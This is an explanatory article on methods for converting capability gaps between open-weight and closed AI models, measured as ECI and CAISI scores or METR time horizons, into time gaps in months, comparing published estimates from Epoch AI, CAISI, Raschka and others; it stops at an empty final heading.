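# Converting capability gaps between AI models into gaps measured in time

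## Capability scores, capability gaps and time gaps

Researchers measure one AI model's lead over another in points or in months. A lead in points is the difference between their scores on a scale built from test results. A lead in months is how long ago the leading developers had a model only as good as their rivals' current one. The conversion factor between points and months is constant while AI improves at a steady pace, but it changes when the pace does.

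In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measured a capability gap in both points and months. They compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. Their points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11, and by an average of four months.

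A chart of score against date shows how 8 points and four months can describe the same rivals. One line tracks the leader, the best closed model available on each date, and a lower line tracks the follower, the best open-weight model. Both lines rise in steps because they move only when a better model comes out. The capability gap is the vertical distance between the lines on a given date, which is the leader's score minus the follower's. The time gap is the horizontal distance from the follower's score today back to the leader's line, which is the number of months since the leader reached or passed that score. The time gap for a given capability gap depends on how steeply the leader's line climbs in between, so 8 points may correspond to a few months on a steep stretch or more than a year on a shallow one.

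A time gap measured this way is backward-looking. It doesn't measure how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which depends on the follower's future progress.

### Models as students, tasks as exam questions

Scores on such a scale come from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who took different exams. Applied to AI, it treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Percentages of right answers are less suitable for comparing models over several years, because models eventually all score near 100% on a given benchmark and because two models have often taken entirely different tests.

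CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) sets out the simplest form. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models.) Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The success rate rises to 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above, and falls to 27% when it is one unit below.

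CAISI can't observe θ or δ directly, so it finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of how each model did on each task. The estimates depend on one another: a task counts as hard if able models fail it, and a model counts as able if it solves hard tasks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on one scale if enough other models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks to link their results.

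The formula depends only on the difference θ − δ, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and a score is meaningful only when compared with another score.

The fit also uses no dates. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes the current version of the ECI, states that benchmark performance is the only input and that the calculation assumes nothing about how capability relates to release date or computing power. Release dates are used only afterwards, when someone plots the scores against them.

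### What a point is worth

A lead in CAISI's points corresponds to a ratio of odds, where odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Under the formula above, the odds equal e^(θ − δ), so one extra unit of ability multiplies a model's odds by e, about 2.7, on every task. CAISI scales that unit to about 174 points, so a 400-point lead means ten times the odds. Elo ratings in chess use the same convention.

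The effect of a tenfold increase in the odds of success depends on the starting success rate. If the weaker model solves a task 1% of the time, a model 400 points higher solves it 9% of the time. A starting rate of 10% rises to 53%, and a starting rate of 90% rises to 99%.

In May, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each with a margin of 28 points. This capability gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of success on any given task. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, where the frontier is the highest score that any released model had reached by a given date.

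The factor of 14 applies to individual tasks, not to a benchmark's average. On PortBench, a CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GPT-5.5 averaged 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%. The odds corresponding to those averages differ by a factor of only 4.5. Part of the reason is that a benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty. On tasks where both models nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, even a large multiple of the odds hardly changes the percentage.

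Points on different CAISI scales aren't comparable either. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, also uses a scale on which 400 points correspond to tenfold odds, but that scale covers only cyber tasks. CAISI fits its cyber scale separately from its overall one, so a model has a different score on each.

An ECI point has no single reading in odds. Epoch works with scores on whole benchmarks, and some benchmarks separate models more sharply than others, so the formula has an extra term, a slope α for each benchmark:

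expected score = σ(α × [C − D]),

where C is the model's capability (its ECI) and D the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI illustrates the effect with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. To go from an expected 20% to an expected 80%, a model needs about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. The 8 points between open and closed models differ in the same way. If the follower stands at 150 and the leader at 158, the formula predicts 59% against 73% on WeirdML, and 72% against 93% on ARC-AGI.

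Epoch anchors the ECI scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models, and an 8-point gap is two fifths of it.

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI. When Epoch launched the index, for instance, a 5-point rise corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. By that rough rule, a model with an 8-point lead would have a time horizon about three times as long. However, *General capability—and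 capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no available measure of AI capability, including the ECI, has truly equal steps.

### Five models

One open-weight model and four closed ones are enough to illustrate every conversion method. The open-weight model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the follower. Google DeepMind made one of the closed models, Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI made the other three. GPT-5.4 Pro was the leader when Kimi K2.6 came out, and GPT-5.5 Pro replaced it as leader three days later.

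| Model | Access | Release date | ECI, May 2026 edition | ECI, September 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | closed | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 158.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open-weight | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 151.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | closed | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | 161.7 |

There are two columns of scores because Epoch re-estimates the whole index as results come in. Its estimates of model ability and benchmark difficulty depend on one another, so a new benchmark or model can move the score of an old model whose own results have not changed. Epoch says in its FAQ that values "may shift slightly", which is accurate for most single scores but less so for gaps. Between the edition that Edwards and Emberson used and Epoch AI's edition of September 2026, Kimi K2.6 fell by 0.6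 points and GPT-5.5 Pro rose by 2.4, which widened the capability gap between them from 7.8 points to 10.7, although neither model had changed. A change of method may have contributed, since the May analysis estimated its uncertainty by resampling the benchmark results and the current methodology uses a Bayesian fit.

An older comparison changed even more between editions. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average gap between open-weight models and the frontier at around 7 points, and likened it to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the May 2026 edition, o3 scores 147.3, less than 3 points below GPT-5. The figures of 7 points in October and 8 points in May therefore don't show that the gap grew by one point. A calculation has to take all its scores from a single edition, and the scores for the five models here come from the May 2026 edition.

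The scores are also uncertain within an edition. In May, the interval around Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6 ran from 148.4 to 159.3, almost reaching GPT-5.5 Pro's score. The ranking seems less doubtful than that interval alone would imply, because every model's interval in the table extends between 7.6 and 8.1 points above its score. This suggests that recent models share most of the error, so a different sample of results would raise all their scores together and barely change the gaps between them. The interval for the average gap is narrower, at 7 to 11 points, which is consistent with this explanation.

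### Steady progress

Suppose that the frontier gains r points every month without fail. During a time gap of T months the leader then gains r × T points. It began those months at the follower's present score, so the points it gained are exactly the capability gap G. Hence G = r × T, or

time gap = capability gap / pace.

If the leader gains 1.5 points a month, a 6-point gap equals a four-month gap. This conversion does not depend on the follower's speed. It assumes only that the leader's score rises at a constant rate between the two dates.

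The published gaps of eight points and four months imply a pace of 24 points a year, but Epoch AI measures about 14 points a year for the frontier since September 2024. Much of the difference comes from a lenient rule for deciding when one model matched another. Under a stricter rule, Edwards and Emberson get a gap of six months, which lowers the implied pace to 16 points a year.

The identity fails when r changes, which causes most of the difficulty in the conversion. r has changed at least once in the index's short history. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. After four months at such a faster pace, a follower that has stayed four months behind throughout is nearly twice as far behind in points as it was before the change, while a follower that started four months behind and kept the same gap in points is just over two months behind.

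## Finding the date when the leader had the follower's score

Date matching finds the time gap without using the pace, by looking up when the leader had the follower's present score. If L(d) is the frontier score on date d, and the follower has score s on date t, then

time gap = t − d, where L(d) = s.

Statistics already has a formal version of this comparison, called S-time-distance. *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures* (Sicherl, 2011) proposed it as a complement to existing methods. It measures the time between the dates when two series reach the same level of a variable.

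The equation L(d) = s rarely has a solution for AI models, because the frontier rises in steps and skips most scores. Analysts therefore have to choose a date near the jump, and their choice can change the estimated time gap by months.

### Kimi K2.6 between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro

Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, but no leader ever had exactly that score. GPT-5 led with 150.0 from 7 August 2025 until Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 153.5 on 18 November. Several dates for the match are therefore defensible.

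| Date chosen for the match | Date | Time gap on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-5, the best past leader that Kimi K2.6 outscored | 7 August 2025 | 256 days (8.4 months) |
| Point on a straight line between the two releases | 24 September 2025 | 208 days (6.8 months) |
| Release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first leader above Kimi K2.6 | 18 November 2025 | 153 days (5.0 months) |

The strict answer is 153 days, or about five months, because the leader first reached or passed 151.6 on 18 November. Users of closed models had therefore had access to a better model for that long when Kimi K2.6 came out. Counting from GPT-5's release gives a longer gap because it starts when the leader was still 1.6 points below Kimi K2.6's score. The straight line assumes that the leader improved a little every day between releases. That may be closer to what happens inside a company, where work on the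 next model continues while the old one is on sale, but outsiders can't check it.

A new closed model doesn't affect the time gap when it comes out. On 20 April the capability gap between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro was 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the capability gap to 7.8 points. The time gap grew from 153 days to 156, but only because three days had passed. GPT-5.5 Pro will affect the time gap only when an open-weight model comes near its score.

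Some analysts use the first date on which the leader reached the follower's score, and others use the last date on which the leader had not surpassed it. The two dates are a day apart for Kimi K2.6, but they can be far apart when scores tie. For example, an open-weight model released on 20 April with a score of exactly 150.0 would have been 256 days behind by the first method, because GPT-5 reached 150.0 in August. It would have been 154 days behind by the second, because no model beat 150.0 until Gemini 3 Pro. Exact ties are rare on an index with decimals, but they are common on an index that uses whole numbers, or on any index if an analyst treats statistically indistinguishable scores as equal.

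### A day longer every day

A model's score doesn't change after release, and neither does the date when the leader passed that score. The time gap therefore grows by one day each day until a better follower appears, and then it drops.

Epoch's May scores show one full cycle of the gap growing and shrinking. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, the predecessor of Kimi K2.6, on 27 January 2026. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2, a level the frontier had passed 173 days earlier with GPT-5. By 19 April the gap had grown to 255 days. Kimi K2.6 cut it to 153 days the next day, and by 28 May it had grown to 191.

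How far the gap drops depends on which of the leader's earlier record scores the new model reaches, and only loosely on how much better the new model is. On 7 April another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.1, which scored 149.9 and raised the best open-weight score by 1.7 points. The time gap stayed at 243 days because GLM-5.1 was 0.06 points short of GPT-5. A score 0.1 points higher would have cut the gap to 140 days. The margin of error on these scores is several points, so that 103-day difference is just noise.

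The most recent general estimate, from December, shows how published figures grow daily. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dates open-weight models with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, this index comes from item response theory, as the ECI does. Raschka's "first date reached" rule counts back from the day an open-weight model's parameters became public to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded its score. When Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, it was 64 days behind the closed model it matched, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed.

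So a gap quoted on release day is the shortest it will be until the next release. Between the releases of Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6, the average gap was 214 days, 41 more than on the day Kimi K2.5 came out. An average over all days will be longer than an average over release days, even if both use the same scores and rule.

Trends through release-day gaps can also mislead. Around June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a line of best fit through such gaps until it reached zero, on the date in the title. The post cast doubt on the forecast because the line came from a single benchmark. On 3 December, Raschka still measured a gap of 93 days, though he used a different index.

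### Epoch AI's daily average

Epoch AI calculated its May 2026 figure of four months by averaging the daily gap, which rose and fell, over the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score so far. It then found the most recent date on which the leader at the time was not significantly better than that model, and counted the days from then to the day in question.

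Epoch tested whether a past leader was significantly better than an open-weight model by resampling its benchmark results at random, with replacement, and refitting the whole index to each resample. Each refit gives every model a slightly different score. Epoch counted the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it beat the past leader in at least 5% of the refits. Epoch compared the two models within the same refit, so errors they share largely cancel out.

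The 5% threshold favors the follower, because a past leader can come out ahead in 95 refits out of 100 and still count as matched. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 1.9 points higher than Kimi K2.6. If Kimi K2.6 beat it in 5% of the refits, the matching date would move from 17 November to 10 December, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, and the gap at release would shrink from 154 days to 131. If Kimi K2.6 also beat GPT-5.2 Pro, which was 2.6 points ahead, in 5% of the refits, the date would move to 4 February and the gap would shrink to 75 days.

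Under this rule, noisier scores shorten the measured gap. With fewer benchmark results, the refits would scatter more widely, more past leaders would fall within the 5% threshold, and the follower would seem closer without having improved. Epoch's stricter rule requires the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher than the past leader's, and it gives a gap of six months. Six months seems the better central estimate, and four months is nearer to the shortest gap that the scores allow.

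Epoch AI's earlier study, from October 2025, averaged over scores instead of days. It measured the horizontal distance between the two lines at each ECI level that both had reached, using data from January 2023 onwards. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The capability gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. This study also accepted near-ties, so it counted DeepSeek-V2, at 125, as having caught up with GPT-4, at 126, after about 14 months. By contrast, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for a time.

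Averaging over levels weights each point on the scale equally, however long the follower stayed there, and leaves out levels the follower has not yet reached. The two studies are weak evidence that the gap grew. Epoch describes the 2026 estimate of four months as slightly larger than the earlier one, but the two estimates cover different periods and average differently, and four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval.

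### One clock for each score

Analysts can also match dates on individual benchmarks, without a combined index. They set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measure the time from when a closed model first passes a threshold to when an open-weight model does. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so the gap is 130 days at any threshold where o1-preview was the first closed model to pass and R1 was the first open-weight model. Raschka gets the same 130 days for R1 from his combined index.

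One release can give different time gaps at different score levels. Kimi K2.6 was the first follower to reach both 150 and 151 on the ECI. The gap is 256 days at 150, which GPT-5 reached first, and 153 days at 151, which Gemini 3 Pro reached first. Both gaps are correct for their own level.

On 17 benchmarks, with about 110 usable crossings, this method gave a gap of 4 to 6 months in 2026 on public tests, whose questions anyone can see, and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has since grown on both kinds of test.

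The method depends on which models were tested. If nobody ran an important open-weight model on a benchmark, the gap measured on that benchmark will be too long, so the analyst has to judge which threshold crossings to discard. Luck also lengthens the measured gap. The first model past a threshold has often scored a little above its true ability, and evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross early.

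The tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows a different history. It applies "first date reached" to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score separate from the Progress Index. The gap peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months. Timing explains part of the conflict, because V3 came out less than four weeks before R1, so a peak in December and a low in January can belong to the same drop. The later trends still disagree, with one rising and the other falling. The tracker scores old models on a current set of hard benchmarks, which may explain some of the disagreement, but the direction of the trend since early 2025 remains unsettled.

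### CAISI's match with an older model

CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, which in 2026 was nearly the same as comparing open-weight models with closed ones. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, performed similarly to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

This match counts from the release of a comparable older model, as the 256-day figure for Kimi K2.6 does. If Gemini 3 Pro was also the next model to pass GPT-5 on CAISI's scale, counting from its release instead would give 157 days, or just over five months.

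However, CAISI's trend lines also give a gap of eight months, and they don't depend on any single pair of models. For each country, CAISI takes the models that beat every earlier model from that country, starting with OpenAI's o1, and fits a straight line through their scores by least squares. The horizontal distance between the lines doesn't jump with each release. But a straight line assumes a steady pace of progress, an assumption that date matching otherwise avoids.

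In July, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of about six months. That is two months shorter than the gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it may not mean the gap has shrunk, because CAISI had changed its tests. The July evaluation left out abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 46% and GPT-5.5 had scored 79% in the May evaluation.

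A single figure in months can hide large differences between benchmarks. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, and reported results for each benchmark but no overall gap in months. On SMT 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1%, above the closed models GPT-5 (91.8%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (82.2%), so date matching shows no lag behind either. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, it scored 56.2% against 66.7% for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had released that model in May, so the gap on this benchmark was at least five and a half months.

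### Four, six and eight months

Published gaps differ partly because of the choice of matching date. The choice of tests explains at least as much of the spread, as two models with several published matches show.

| Follower | Tests | Closed model matched | Time gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
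| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's suite | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's suite | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |

Using the shorter way of counting would reduce CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro from eight months to about five, which is still more than twice the tracker's figure. The rest of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On three mathematics benchmarks in CAISI's suite, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 96% and 97%, slightly above Claude Opus 4.6. Scores this close to the maximum can't distinguish a recent leader from an older one. But on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 16 percentage points.

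Developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily towards public benchmarks, which would make those models look more recent on public tests than on private ones. The difference could instead come from hosting errors, because evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. Such an error can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud hardware that it controlled and first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science benchmark. CAISI also committed to its suite before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report.

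Epoch's four-month estimate uses a lenient rule and an index that, Epoch warns, may make open-weight models look better than they are. The stricter rule gives six months on the same index. CAISI's eight-month estimate uses harder, partly private tests and is counted from an older model's release.

Estimates from the autumn of 2026 vary just as much. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, put the gap at about 4.4 months on METR's time horizons. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. On cyber tasks, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives 6 to 7 months, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives 4 to 7 months.

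The time gap also depends on which model is chosen as the follower. Raschka's 93-day figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. The best American open-weight model on the same day, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Many users can't run the largest open-weight models. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, needs 64 or more specialised chips. For someone with a single server, the relevant follower is a weaker model with a longer time gap.

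All these procedures use public release dates, and companies may have a model for months before they release it. If the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does, the gap between what the two developers have in-house is larger than the published one:

in-house time gap = published time gap + leader's delay − follower's delay.

If the published gap is five months, but the leader waited three months to release its model and the follower waited one, the actual gap is seven months. Epoch and Raschka both warn that closed developers may have reached a given score before they released a model with that score, but the delays are mostly unknown.

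## Dividing a score difference by the rate of progress

Rate division converts points into months by dividing the capability gap by the pace of progress, without looking up any past leading model. This is convenient when the record of old scores is incomplete, or when a company publishes only a chart of its own recent models. However, any error in the pace also affects the result. If the estimated pace is twice the true pace, the estimated time gap will be half its true size.

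Because AI has had more than one pace, the same 8 points can equal six months or nearly twelve.

### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI dates the acceleration to 8 April 2024. Its analysts fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on the ECI between December 2021 and December 2025. They tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint and kept the one with the smallest total squared error. The frontier gained 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast.

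Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared the fits with the AIC and the BIC, two standard scores that penalise a model for each extra parameter. The fit with a breakpoint scored better on both. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, it scored better in 90% of the samples on the AIC and in about 80% on the BIC. An acceleration is likely, but its size and date are much less certain. The 90% intervals run from 6 to 11 points a year for the old pace, from 13 to 18 for the new one, and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. The speed-up could be as small as 1.3 times or as large as 3.1 times.

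That analysis considered only straight lines. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, including an exponential and a hyperbola, to four measures of capability. It judged each curve mainly by how well it predicted scores up to six months beyond the data used to fit it. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), two separate lines did best, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

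The fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, showed no acceleration; a single straight line fitted best. Epoch suggests that WeirdML's problems, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools, don't resemble the tasks on which companies have recently trained their models. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change reliably. If the result is right, a WeirdML lead converts into months at the same rate in 2026 as in 2024, unlike an ECI lead.

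In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI measured progress of 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024 and 6 points a year for other models. The trend line for reasoning models starts about 4.7 points above the line for other models on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

Dividing by a steady rate misstates the time gap when the frontier rises in a jump like that. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released on 26 December 2024, scored 133.1 in the September 2026 edition, while the leader, OpenAI's o1, scored 142.7. Dividing the gap of 9.6 points by 14 points a year gives 8.2 months, and dividing it by 6 gives 19 months. But OpenAI's o1-mini had raised the frontier from 130.0 to 136.6 on 12 September, so the frontier had passed DeepSeek-V3's score only three and a half months before that model's release. Division would give that answer only at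 a rate of 33 points a year, which neither trend line supports.

### Eight points in months

The average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026, 8 points with an interval from 7 to 11, converts as follows.

| Pace of the frontier | 7 points | 8 points | 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 points a year (before April 2024) | 10.1 months | 11.5 months | 15.8 months |
| 14 points a year (reasoning models since September 2024) | 6.0 months | 6.9 months | 9.4 months |
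| 15.5 points a year (after April 2024) | 5.4 months | 6.2 months | 8.5 months |

The top row is wrong for this gap because the closed leaders gained all 8 points after the slow period ended. In 2025, more than a year after the pace changed, they passed the scores of the best open-weight models of early 2026. The two lower rows give six to seven months, which is close to the six months Epoch AI found by strict date matching and well above the four months from the lenient rule. Rate division has no equivalent of the lenient rule because it uses the best estimates of the scores and does not count a near-tie as a match.

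The pace has an interval too. With a 7-point gap and a pace of 18 points a year, the time gap would be 4.7 months. With an 11-point gap and 13 points a year, it would be 10.2 months. The gap and the pace are unlikely to both be at these extremes, so the plausible range is narrower than 4.7 to 10.2 months, but it is wider than the bottom row alone implies. The 8 points also come from the May 2026 scores, while the paces come from other versions of the index, in one of which the newest leaders score a point or two higher.

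Some gaps do reach back past a change of pace. An analyst then has to split the points and divide each part by the pace at which the leader gained it:

time gap = (points gained since the change / new pace) + (points gained before it / old pace).

Suppose a follower is 12 points behind, and the leader gained the first 4 of those points at 8.3 a year and the other 8 at 15.5 a year. The first 4 took 5.8 months and the other 8 took 6.2, so the time gap is 12 months. Dividing all 12 points by the newer rate would give only 9.3 months, and dividing them all by the older rate would give over 17.

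### Measures that grow by doubling

METR's time horizon needs a different formula because it grows by multiplication. If the frontier's horizon doubles every D days, then after T days it has grown by a factor of 2^(T/D). Setting that factor equal to the ratio between the leader's horizon and the follower's, and solving for T, gives

time gap = log2(ratio) × doubling time.

The logarithm gives the lead in doublings. A twofold lead is one doubling, a threefold lead is about 1.6, and a fourfold lead is two.

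In January, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published doubling times for three periods. The horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series from 2019, which METR rounds to seven months, every 131 days for models from 2023 onwards, and every 89 days for models from 2024 onwards. A twofold lead therefore equals about six and a half, four or three months, depending on the period.

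METR got these three figures by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon three times, each time with a later starting year, not by looking for breakpoints. The periods overlap, so the 196-day average includes the fast recent years, and progress before 2024 must have been slower than that average. Epoch AI searched METR's data for a breakpoint and found one in October 2024, when progress accelerated by 40%.

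The 89-day figure is the least certain. METR gives a 95% interval for the 131 days, from 107 to 161, but none for the 89. When METR revised its test, going from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. At the since-2023 rate, a twofold lead therefore converts to about a month less than before. The new test lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5, which made the slope between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

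The newest models are also harder to measure, because few of the tasks are still difficult for them. In the January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, records a March 2026 correction to the measurements and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

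Equal ratios between time horizons may not represent equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed this easier range around 2024, so some of the measured speed-up since then may come from easier doublings.

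The rate of progress also depends on the kind of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites data on real research tasks inside OpenAI. The length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. If he is right, a twofold lead in task length on real research corresponds to more months than the same lead on METR's tests.

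The formula can be tested on Kimi K2 Thinking, an actual follower. When it came out on 6 November 2025, its horizon was about 54 minutes, and the leader, GPT-5, had 138 minutes on the same version of the test. The ratio is 2.5, or 1.35 doublings. Multiplying by that version's doubling times gives a gap of 8.7 months for the full series, 7.3 months since 2023 and 4.8 months since 2024. Date matching gives 8.4 months, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 56 minutes on 24 February. The full-series estimate, which uses the slowest pace, came closest, and the estimate from the most recent pace was more than three months too short. This result was partly luck, because if Kimi K2 Thinking had scored three minutes higher, the match would have been with o3, from April, and the gap would have been 6.7 months.

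### Which pace to use

Analysts can choose among at least four rates of progress: the frontier's long-run average, its latest rate, its rate over the interval between the two models, and the follower's own rate. For Kimi K2.6, which was 6.1 ECI points behind GPT-5.4 Pro on 20 April 2026, the May edition of the index gives these results:

| Pace | Measured between | Points a year | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
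| Long-run average | GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 10.7 | 6.9 months |
| Latest slope | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February 2026) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March 2026) | 28.7 | 2.6 months |
| Stretch between the two models | 18 November 2025 and 20 April 2026 | 14.6 | 5.0 months |
| Follower's own slope | DeepSeek-R1's update (May 2025) and Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 10.5 | 7.0 months |

Only the slope measured between the two models gives the same time gap as date matching, and it must, because it is calculated from that gap. The leader passed Kimi K2.6's score on 18 November, 153 days before Kimi K2.6 came out. A rise of 6.1 points over 153 days is 14.6 points a year, and dividing 6.1 by 14.6 returns 153 days. An analyst who can calculate this slope already knows the time gap, so the division adds no information.

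This slope also depends on the awkward choice of a matching date, so two analysts may disagree about the pace because they chose different dates. Gemini 3 Pro passed Kimi K2.6's score by 1.9 points on 18 November, and the frontier gained only the other 4.3 points in the following months. Counting from GPT-5's release instead makes the gap 256 days and lowers the slope to 8.7 points a year.

The long-run average underestimates the current pace because it includes 2023, when the frontier barely moved, and the error grows whenever progress speeds up. However, it uses many models. The latest slope uses only two, released a fortnight apart and scoring 1.1 points apart, so a small error in either score changes the slope a lot. Starting from GPT-5.2 Pro in December instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro in February cuts the latest slope to 15.4 points a year and raises the time gap from 2.6 months to 4.8.

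Moving the breakpoint in a trend by one model can more than double the estimated rate of progress. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, fitted two lines to the scores of Anthropic's models. The later line rose 28.8 points a year when the breakpoint was at Claude Opus 4.5, and 67.4 points a year when it was one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6. A 10-point lead would be worth about four months at the first rate and less than two at the second.

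The follower's own slope measures how fast the follower has been gaining points, so it can't be used to work out when the leader had the same score. Dividing the score gap by the follower's slope from Kimi K2.5 to Kimi K2.6 gives 4.9 months, almost the same as date matching, but only because the open-weight and closed records were rising at similar rates that spring. The follower's slope is relevant to forecasting when the follower will catch up.

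A fixed pace also makes the time gap respond to the wrong events. When GPT-5.5 Pro widened the capability gap to 7.8 points, the time gap calculated at 14.6 points a year would have risen from 5.0 months to 6.4 in three days, then stayed there until the next release. Averaging over several months smooths out most of these differences, which helps explain why the 8-point average converts so well. Rate division is at best a rough check for a single pair of models on a single day.

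### Months of learning

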